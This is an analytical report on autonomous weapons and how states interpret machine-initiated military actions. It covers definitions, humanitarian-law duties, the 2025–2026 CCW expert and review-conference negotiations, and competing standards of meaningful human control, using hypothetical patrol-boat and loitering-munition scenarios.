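# Autonomous weapons and the interpretation of machine-initiated military action

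## What is a machine-initiated military action?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target without intervention by a human operator. The category includes both naval mines, which lie in the water until a ship sets them off, and armed drones that recognise vehicles with machine-learning software. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of that discussion concerns the people a weapon might hit, particularly whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who must answer for its errors.

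Autonomous weapons can also make it harder for governments to interpret each other's actions. When one state's forces fire on another's, the state under fire treats the shot as evidence of what the other government wants, and uses it to help decide whether to protest, wait or shoot back. This inference depends on someone having intended the shot. If an autonomous weapon fired, there may have been no such intention, or a commander may have formed it months earlier when choosing the conditions under which the weapon would fire.

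A machine-initiated military action is a use or show of force that a system's own processing triggers, without a person ordering that particular act. The definition includes shows of force because when an uncrewed boat aims its gun at a ship or cuts across its bow without firing, the ship's captain still has to work out whether somebody is making a threat. Most such actions result from delegation, a decision by people to let a system start certain actions under set conditions. A fault or a hacker can also trigger an action that people never delegated to the system.

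### A definition by function

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this as the standard view, shared by many states, campaign groups and scholars. In September 2026, CCW experts adopted a text, examined in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that keeps the same core definition and adds a condition about loss of life.

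*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how a machine initiates an attack. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure features of the surroundings such as heat, movement, shape, speed, sound and radar emissions. The system compares those readings with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing it should attack, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence, since a mine with a crude sensor works the same way.

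Some governments and scholars have preferred a stricter definition. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition serves a political aim and differs from how most people in the debate use the term. A government using this definition could also sincerely say it owned no autonomous weapons, even if one of its boats had recently opened fire based on a radar match.

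Lundgren and Wood fix a smaller problem with the standard view. If an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, then strictly speaking a broken one no longer counts, and regulations on autonomous weapons no longer cover it. They therefore define these weapons by what they do "if properly functioning", so a boat that fires because its radar has failed is still an autonomous weapon.

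Lundgren and Wood do not accept that the machine decides anything, because they hold that machines only execute processes. The ICRC also rejects this, holding that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. The ICRC's position concerns who must judge whether an attack is lawful, and it is compatible with calling an action machine-initiated. The term identifies what immediately triggered the act and leaves open who must answer for it.

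### Where the person stands

People and machines can divide the work of an attack in three ways, and the differences matter to anyone trying to infer intent.

A system that requires human approval may find a target, track it and aim, but it does not attack until a person approves that specific attack. Such a system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A person ordered the resulting strike, even if they relied heavily on the information the machine displayed.

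A supervised autonomous weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US definition expressly includes such weapons because they attack without further human input. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. How much this supervision matters depends on how long the operator has to act. A supervisor who has ten minutes to object and stays silent has more or less endorsed the strike, whereas one who has two seconds has endorsed very little, and the state under attack cannot tell how long the supervisor had. Whether supervision amounts to the meaningful human control that many states demand is a separate legal debate.

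In the remaining arrangement, no person takes part after activation, either because the designers provided no way to stop the weapon or because it is out of radio contact. Mines are the oldest case. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, judge that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility. This seems right for machines that have escaped their makers' control altogether, but a machine-initiated action requires only a few seconds in which the weapon acts without anyone having ordered it to.

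Machine-initiated fire is already ordinary in some defensive weapons. Close-in weapon systems are radar-directed guns, usually on warships, that shoot down missiles just before impact. Active protection systems defend tanks against incoming rockets in a similar way. The ICRC lists both as already in use and as autonomous, at least in some of their modes, and notes that the operator can cancel or suspend an attack. Few governments would find it hard to interpret a burst fired at an incoming missile. These systems almost always target munitions and mostly operate where there are no civilians.

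Loitering munitions are harder to classify because not all of them choose their own targets. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, describes them as weapons that stay over an area for a prolonged period, waiting for targets to appear. It cites the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars and which its maker advertises as an "Autonomous Weapon for All Weather". The ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. It also sees militaries moving towards offensive weapons of this kind and towards a wider range of targets and situations.

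Drones with autonomous final guidance fall just outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has already chosen the target. A pilot picks out a vehicle, the software locks on, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The same drone would count as autonomous if its software searched an area for anything resembling a tank. The two attacks could look identical from the ground, and outsiders often cannot find out afterwards which kind occurred. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, observed in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

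### One system, several modes

The word "autonomous" applies better to a function than to a vehicle. Lundgren and Wood break an attack into the steps that the US military uses (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and point out that a system's degree of autonomy may differ at each. Letting a machine track something that a person has identified raises far fewer worries than letting it find targets itself. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

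Modes can also change during a mission. Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed drones sent out only for reconnaissance. When the drones find enemy positions, their human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike". The airframe, missiles and flight path stay the same, so an observer who had correctly concluded that a human pilot controlled the weapon could be wrong an hour later.

The U.S. Navy's 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft is an example of mixed control. According to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), operators either drive the boat manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and they can run the boats singly or as a swarm. Following an assigned target makes the boat's steering autonomous, but not its use of force. In July 2026, one of these boats took part in its first live-fire exercise,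 the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii.

Distance or damage may force an uncrewed boat to change its mode of control without anyone choosing the change. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question in its title. If the controlling ship sinks or an enemy jams the link, the boat will stop, go home, continue with its last instructions, or fall back on its own rules. Its designers decide which in advance, and other navies will not usually know their decision.

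### The patrol boat in the strait

Armed uncrewed vessels are already in use. Military Times reported that US forces first used sea drones in combat in July 2026, when three of them struck a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, covered a US order for 30 larger craft that September. Later that month, an American carrier group sailed for the Middle East with a 42-metre uncrewed ship, which a person familiar with it identified in The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). The acting Navy secretary asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Shephard Media noted that the navy had not disclosed the vessel or what it carried.

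Suppose State A and State B are at peace and both claim the waters of a strait. State A keeps an uncrewed patrol boat there, armed with a machine gun. An operator ashore can steer the boat and fire the gun. In another mode, the boat follows a rule its commanders have loaded, which is to warn any vessel that comes within 500 metres at speed and fire if it keeps coming. One evening the patrol boat fires a burst and hits a coastguard cutter from State B.

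Five explanations fit.

- It was an ordered attack. The boat was under remote control, and an officer of State A chose to fire on the cutter.
- It was a foreseen trigger. State A's commanders knew that State B's cutters often came this close at speed, and they loaded the rule expecting the boat to fire on them. Nobody ordered this burst, but somebody chose the policy that produced it.
- It was an unforeseen trigger. The cutter was racing to a capsized fishing boat that happened to lie beyond the patrol boat. The commanders had smugglers in mind when they wrote the rule and never thought about a rescue. The boat did precisely what they had told it to do.
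- It was a malfunction. The cutter was a kilometre away and a radar fault put it at 300 metres, or the software mistook its slow turn for a high-speed approach. The rule, correctly applied, would have kept the gun silent.
- It was interference. A third party fed the boat false signals or broke into its controls, perhaps because it stood to gain from a quarrel between A and B.

Only the ordered attack is clearly not machine-initiated. An attack caused by interference may or may not be, depending on what the intruder does. An intruder who deceives the sensors exploits the boat's own processing, while one who seizes the controls and fires has ordered the shot, though not on behalf of State A.

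The less obvious of these explanations come from known weaknesses of autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns that opponents can hack or spoof these weapons, that the weapons may interact in unforeseen ways with their surroundings and with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, and that a person or object other than the intended target can trigger a strike. The unforeseen trigger could also be another autonomous weapon: if State B's vessel were uncrewed too, each boat's programmed response could set off the other's in an exchange that neither government had planned.

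Some of the five explanations overlap. Suppose trials had shown that the software misjudged one approach in a thousand, and State A deployed the boat anyway. A misidentification would then be both a malfunction and a foreseeable result of the decision to deploy, even if the commanders did not want it. Similarly, spoofing usually works by triggering a rule that is itself sound. A careful investigator might therefore choose two of the five explanations.

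In the first hour, State B has no such investigator. It has the cutter's radar track, some video, the damage, and a boat that plainly belongs to State A. The track shows how close the cutter came and how fast, but State B does not know what rule the boat carried, or whether it was following one, so several of the explanations fit whatever the track shows. State A holds the evidence that would distinguish them (the control link record, the rule as loaded, and the raw sensor data) and may itself need days to read it. Yet the explanations have different implications for later encounters. If the attack was ordered, what happens next depends on what State A's leaders want. If the cutter's approach triggered the rule, whether or not State A foresaw this, the next cutter to make the same approach will draw fire again, possibly from every boat that carries the rule, until somebody changes it. A radar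 fault may be confined to one boat. If someone else interfered with the boat, retaliating against State A would punish the wrong party.

Several sets of rules are relevant to the event. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits how a state may fight with such a weapon. It may not apply here, because the strait was at peace until the burst and lawyers disagree about how little violence is enough to start an armed conflict. The law on the use of force, found chiefly in the UN Charter, determines whether State A has used force unlawfully and whether State B may respond in self-defence. The law of state responsibility determines whether an act counts as the act of a state, which is called attribution, and what that state then owes. Rules of engagement are each state's own orders on when its forces may use force, and they will probably influence what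 the cutter's captain does in the next half-minute more than any treaty. Agreements on encounters at sea and in the air set out how crews should signal and keep clear of one another, and which manoeuvres to avoid.

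## What rules apply to autonomous weapons now, and what are states adding?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law (IHL) still covers them because it binds the people who use a weapon, whatever technology the weapon contains. The governments in the Geneva talks agree on this, but they have disagreed for more than a decade about whether IHL is enough.

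IHL applies only in armed conflict, so the patrol boat in its peaceful strait is a poor example here. Suppose instead that State A and State B are at war. State B moves its air-defence radars every few hours around a valley with a town at one end. A commander from State A has a loitering munition. Once launched, it can circle for two hours and dive on any transmitter whose signal matches a stored profile, without anyone choosing which radar it hits.

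### The commander's duties before launch

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A soldier with a rifle applies this rule while looking at the target, but the commander has to apply it to a class of objects before seeing any of them, because the weapon will select targets by matching them to a profile. She must judge whether everything in the valley that could match the profile over the next two hours is a military radar. The town may have an airfield whose approach radar transmits on a similar frequency. She needs to know what else transmits in the valley and how often the munition confused such signals in trials. If she cannot find out, she can redraw the search area to leave out the airfield, or use a different weapon.

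Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Both the harm and the advantage can change after launch. In an open field, the munition would harm only the radar's crew, but it would dive on the same signal if State B had parked the radar behind the town's clinic. The commander therefore has to weigh the harm at every place where a radar might plausibly stand, or exclude the places where she would not accept it. The military advantage shrinks if her air force calls off the raid that she meant the strike to protect, yet the munition will keep searching for the radar.

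Commanders must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet with an autonomous weapon. With a working video link, an operator may notice the clinic and call the munition off. If State B is jamming the link, nobody can do either, so the commander has to compensate in advance, for instance by limiting the flight to twenty minutes, restricting the search to a single stretch of road, or launching when the clinic is closed. How far she must go is open to argument, because "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations.

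Legal review of a weapon happens long before a commander launches it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. State A's reviewers might clear the munition for open country but not near towns. The commander relies on their conclusion because she cannot run the trials herself. Software makes such reviews harder to rely on, because a manufacturer's update can change which signals match the profile, and the munition she launches is then not quite the one the lawyers examined.

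Suppose the munition hits the airfield's approach radar and kills two technicians. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what she expected, given the information reasonably available to her at the time, so the deaths alone do not prove a violation. She may have acted lawfully if the trials were sound and she had good reason to think the airfield was closed, but she probably broke the law if she never asked about it. State B cannot tell these cases apart by inspecting the wreckage, because the difference lies in test results and a conversation in State A's headquarters.

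### Whether those rules are enough

Russia considers existing international law sufficient for autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that international law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for adopting additional restrictions or prohibitions in advance. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. India warned at the same meeting against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. The United States wanted the talks to spell out in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons, and to allow several years for that work.

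The ICRC, which acts as guardian of IHL, thinks the existing rules leave too much open. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, bases its case on the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, which some kinds of AI make worse. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. The UN human rights office worries that machines may be unable to make the complex assessments that the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

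Neither camp thinks a commander may launch a munition whose effects she cannot foresee or limit. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore mostly restate existing law, and Russia has a fairly strong case for calling it unnecessary. A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, however, would forbid some attacks that are lawful today, because IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters unless they are wounded or surrendering. States that want this ban are asking for new law, so opponents who call existing law sufficient are rejecting that aim.

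Existing rules partly cover limits on area and duration. The commander already has to keep the search small enough to judge, but she and her own lawyers decide how small that is. Austria argued at the September meeting that without legal clarity each country would develop its own interpretation. A fixed limit would settle the matter in advance, but it would sometimes forbid a strike that would have harmed nobody. It would also be easier for outsiders to check, because State B could examine a captured munition for a timer that disarms it after thirty minutes but could hardly find out whether a commander had thought carefully enough.

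The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted under the CCW before such weapons had spread. But the advocacy paper that cites this precedent also describes autonomous weapons as already in use, which weakens the comparison. Governments found it easy to give up lasers that hardly any army had, but now they would have to restrict weapons that they own and, in some cases, are using in a war.

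### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*) and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a draft he kept revising, known as the rolling text.

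The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December 2025, shows how far the group had got before the final bargaining. Under that text, states could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They also could not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use. They would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time.

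The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, officially still 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. By then some of this had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria said in the preparatory meeting a week later that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The table compares the December text with what the chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch reported about the outcome.

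| Subject | December 2025 text | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States may not use them | Restrictions remain |
| Making, buying or transferring such weapons | States must refrain | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with international law | Still needed, with new wording |
| Body of law | International law, IHL in particular | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
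| Design and development | Covered along with use | No longer mentioned |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders to give them due regard | No longer mentioned |
| Review of weapons after modification | States should carry it out | Unresolved, according to France and the United States |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Absent, according to France |

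The chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. In the transcript of 3 September, part of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" would have made an existing obligation look optional. He saw no wording that avoided both problems, so he left the subject for later negotiations. Austria and Brazil immediately said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to cover the transfer of such weapons. Switzerland, Brazil, France and Canada still said they could live with the draft, and Switzerland and Brazil warned against cutting it further.

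The December text did not contain the terms predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch lists all four among the references that the final version removed, so they must have been added to the drafts during 2026 and later cut. According to the chair, the final version keeps a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

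The definition fared better. The ICRC had called the July version "workable and principled" in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026) and urged states not to narrow it. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair read into the record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to define these weapons by their design purpose or primary function. A state therefore cannot exclude a weapon by saying that it built the autonomous mode as a backup.

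The chair also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if personnel give it a class of things to attack and it works out which objects belong to that class. The commander's munition, sent to look for radars of a certain type, is an example. The group treated a specific group of targets differently if personnel had determined it themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. The chair's explanation implies that a weapon sent against such a formation falls outside the definition, even if it chooses which of the vehicles to hit.

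The chair's reading defines autonomous weapons by capability. State A's patrol boat can engage targets without an operator, so it counts as one even when an officer ashore is steering it and firing its weapon. This definition makes sense for regulators, who want to know which weapons the rules cover, but it doesn't help State B determine what mode the boat was in when it fired.

Governments also disagreed about the legal effect of the agreed text. Panama stressed that the elements are not binding and cannot weaken existing obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has, and that it would review weapons according to its own obligations. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The report is best read as a list of subjects on which 128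 governments found wording that none would block.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts sent their report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Review conferences take place every five years. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening treaty negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, the five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

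These majorities had little effect in Geneva, because the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a rule book. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots said they wanted the work done in a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

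Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations. The conference had no agenda without agreement on this, so its president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, sent delegates into closed-door consultations. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The dispute lasted so long that the conference did not review how states were implementing the existing convention.

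States argued mainly over a few words in the mandate for future work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the last two days. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgment of the outcome is partisan, but his account of the drafts is detailed and fits the agencies' shorter ones. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its key terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", then "protocol" again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol. The next draft dropped the presumption.

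At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions, and the conference adopted that version. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including, Anews reported, whether it should become a binding protocol.

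Reports differ on how much Russia and the United States were each responsible for weakening the outcome of the talks. Løvold's headline names both. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), quotes activists who accuse both countries of blocking stronger language, but describes the obstruction as largely Russian. Reuters also writes that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, but lists the United States, Russia and Israel together as opponents of binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites diplomats who said that Russia acted in bad faith, while the American delegates sought a statement that everyone could accept.

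These accounts are compatible. The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty, but Russia was the one that held up the agenda and refused the word "negotiate". There is little evidence that the United States would have accepted the word if Russia had not objected. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, quotes Thoeni only as saying that "some delegations" objected to it. The Guardian also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's inclusion is doubtful, because it told the preparatory meeting in September that the next mandate could be one for negotiations.

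Thoeni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a "significant achievement", and Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument remained open. That path is still open, and the mandate is stronger than its predecessor in one way, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than only formulate its elements. But the same 128 states will have to choose between a treaty and a political declaration under the same consensus rule, so a treaty would require Russia to change its mind. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as others did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In September, South Africa and South Korea had argued against splitting up the talks, and South Korea said the process needs all the major states to be effective. A treaty without Russia, Israel and the United States would leave out some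 of the armies it most needs to cover.

### Votes and declarations on military AI

According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, policymakers have since 2023 also paid growing attention to military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, such as software that helps a headquarters make decisions. As with autonomous weapons, resolutions on these uses have passed by large majorities but without the support of some major powers. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5. Another, on the risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia were the chief opponents, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, which reports both votes. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even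 on the states that vote for them.

The main voluntary forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a statement of principles on human control, clear military command and risk assessment, BTW Media reported. The United States and China did not sign. An expert commission advising the summits had gone further, recommending that states never let an AI program authorise a nuclear strike and that they hold a permanent international dialogue on military AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares making such recommendations to "screaming into the void", now that the US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

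### The state on the receiving end

These rules and drafts do little to help State B. They concern the people who build, approve and launch a weapon, and the civilians it may hit. If they mention State B at all, it is as an enemy whose radars are a lawful target.

The December text came closest to addressing the problem in its clauses on accountability. States were to offer understandable interfaces, guidance and training, partly to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements", so the drafters knew that an autonomous weapon may attack something nobody meant it to attack. These measures all apply to State A's own personnel and aim to make such an attack less likely. After an attack, a different clause applies, which requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" in response to incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

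Because the investigation is "internal", State A could look into the airfield strike, discover that an update had altered the profile, withdraw the update and discipline an officer, all without telling State B. If everyone took proper care and the munition still chose wrongly, State A might not even have to investigate, because there may have been no violation. There was also no duty to warn other states where such weapons operate, or to disclose the limits loaded into them. The closest provision encouraged states to exchange their practices on weapons review voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

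The patrol boat is in an even worse position because the strait was at peace. The change of scope that Human Rights Watch reports, from all international law to IHL alone, leaves out the law on the use of force and the law of state responsibility, which State B would need. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists workshops for the delegates on realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons, all of them set in international or non-international armed conflicts.

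There is no sign that the adopted report adds a duty to notify another state of an incident or explain one. When the chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting, he listed a definition, the application of IHL with related prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability, but no such duty. France, Panama and the United States each described what the report had left out or left unfinished, and none of them mentioned it either. It seems never to have been a serious demand. The accountability clauses probably contain less than they did in December. On 3 September the chair cut one of the closing paragraphs to its essence, in his words "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", and France afterwards listed the practical implementation of accountability among the missing subjects.

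Some governments would resist any such duty. Türkiye asked the group to record that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The worry is understandable, because a navy that published the rule its patrol boats follow would tell smugglers and enemies how close they could come. But State B would need to know quickly whether a person had ordered the burst and whether the other boats in the strait would do the same, and it would not need the source code for that.

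The new mandate does not rule out work on how states read one another's intentions, but the question does not fit easily within the mandate's purpose, which Thoeni described as clarifying which weapons IHL prohibits and which it merely allows states to regulate. The most promising opening came from the United States, which suggested in September that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Such an exchange would let State B learn how State A reviews its weapons and trains their operators, but not what rule was loaded into a particular boat or who, if anyone, had fired on State B's cutter.

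## What does meaningful human control require?

Meaningful human control means that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to decide on it and answer for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The next month, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group wanted people to have more control than someone who switches on a machine and walks away.

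In a memorandum to CCW delegates that November, Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason a particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

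State A's patrol boat fails this test in the case where State B's cutter was racing to a capsized fishing boat. The test required somebody in State A to know, before the burst, that a coastguard cutter was approaching and why, and then to choose to fire. State A might reply that its commanders took the positive action when they loaded the firing rule, since the ICRC dates an attack from the weapon's activation. But then the attack lasted as long as the patrol, and the commanders needed to know in advance about every vessel that would come near for weeks. Some weapons that few people object to also fail the test. For example, a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode fires before anyone has examined the particular missile.

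### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven thought the debate focused too much on who presses the button. An engineer far from the battlefield may have much more control than a soldier who approves every proposal on the screen. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their conduct when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper turns this theory into two conditions for machines.

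The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

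State A armed the boat against smugglers and did not want it to shoot at rescuers. Its commanders cared about the difference, but the boat measured only distance and speed, so it fails the tracking condition. It may still pass the tracing condition. The burst traces back to the commander who loaded the rule if she knew how crude it was and that she would have to answer for the result.

A radar fault can produce a different failure. Suppose the engineers knew that the software misjudged one approach in a thousand, but did not know that the navy would station the boat beside a busy channel. The commander knew about the channel but had never seen the trial results. State A as a whole had the knowledge it needed, but the tracing condition requires a single person to have put the two facts together before the boat sailed, and nobody had.

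This account explains how a boat can be out of control while working exactly as built, and it does not require an operator to watch all the time. But it is hard to turn into a rule for navies. Tracking comes in degrees, and no trial can show beforehand that a boat will respond to every reason its commanders would care about, because they may not think to test for some situations, as happened with the rescue.

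### The ICRC's limits

The ICRC's limits on targets, area, duration and scale depend less on guessing what the boat will meet, because they restrict what it can meet. The organisation also wants people to be able to supervise and step in. In a September 2026 debate that the United Nations transcribed, the ICRC's delegate agreed with several governments that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon system. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means anticipating, directing and limiting them.

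The ICRC has pushed hardest to restore the limit on targets. The December 2025 draft restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The July draft dropped that restriction, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it. A civilian bus becomes a military objective by use while it carries soldiers and stops being one when they get off, so an autonomous weapon searching for it may strike after they have left. The ICRC also argues for banning weapons that target people, partly because police and security forces might otherwise acquire them, although human rights law allows officers to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

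That reasoning suits a strait at peace better than most of IHL does. State A's boat treats any vessel that approaches at speed as a target. Under limits like the ICRC's, State A might confine the boat to one stretch of water for one week, let it fire only on types of military attack craft, and make it stop after a single burst until an officer has reviewed the situation. Before arming the boat each week, the commander would have to know who else used that stretch. With these limits, the cutter would probably have been unharmed, even though nobody in State A knew about the rescue.

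The same mistake would probably still be possible under the Geneva draft's limits, because the software could still take a cutter for an attack craft and because, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out, the draft sets no maximum area or time. She was arguing that states had little reason to weaken such general measures, but they are general enough that State A could call a whole strait and a whole season a limit.

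### The American standard

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and operational contexts. A commander can therefore exercise this judgment well before an attack, when she picks the weapon and sets its limits.

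The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the 2023 revision exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. An American reviewer of the patrol boat would want to know whether the people who approved it understood how it treated fast approaches, and whether the commander had the training and information to judge if the rule was sensible for that strait. If both were true, the boat met the standard on the evening it hit the cutter. The reviewer might still fault the design, because the commander meant the rule for smugglers.

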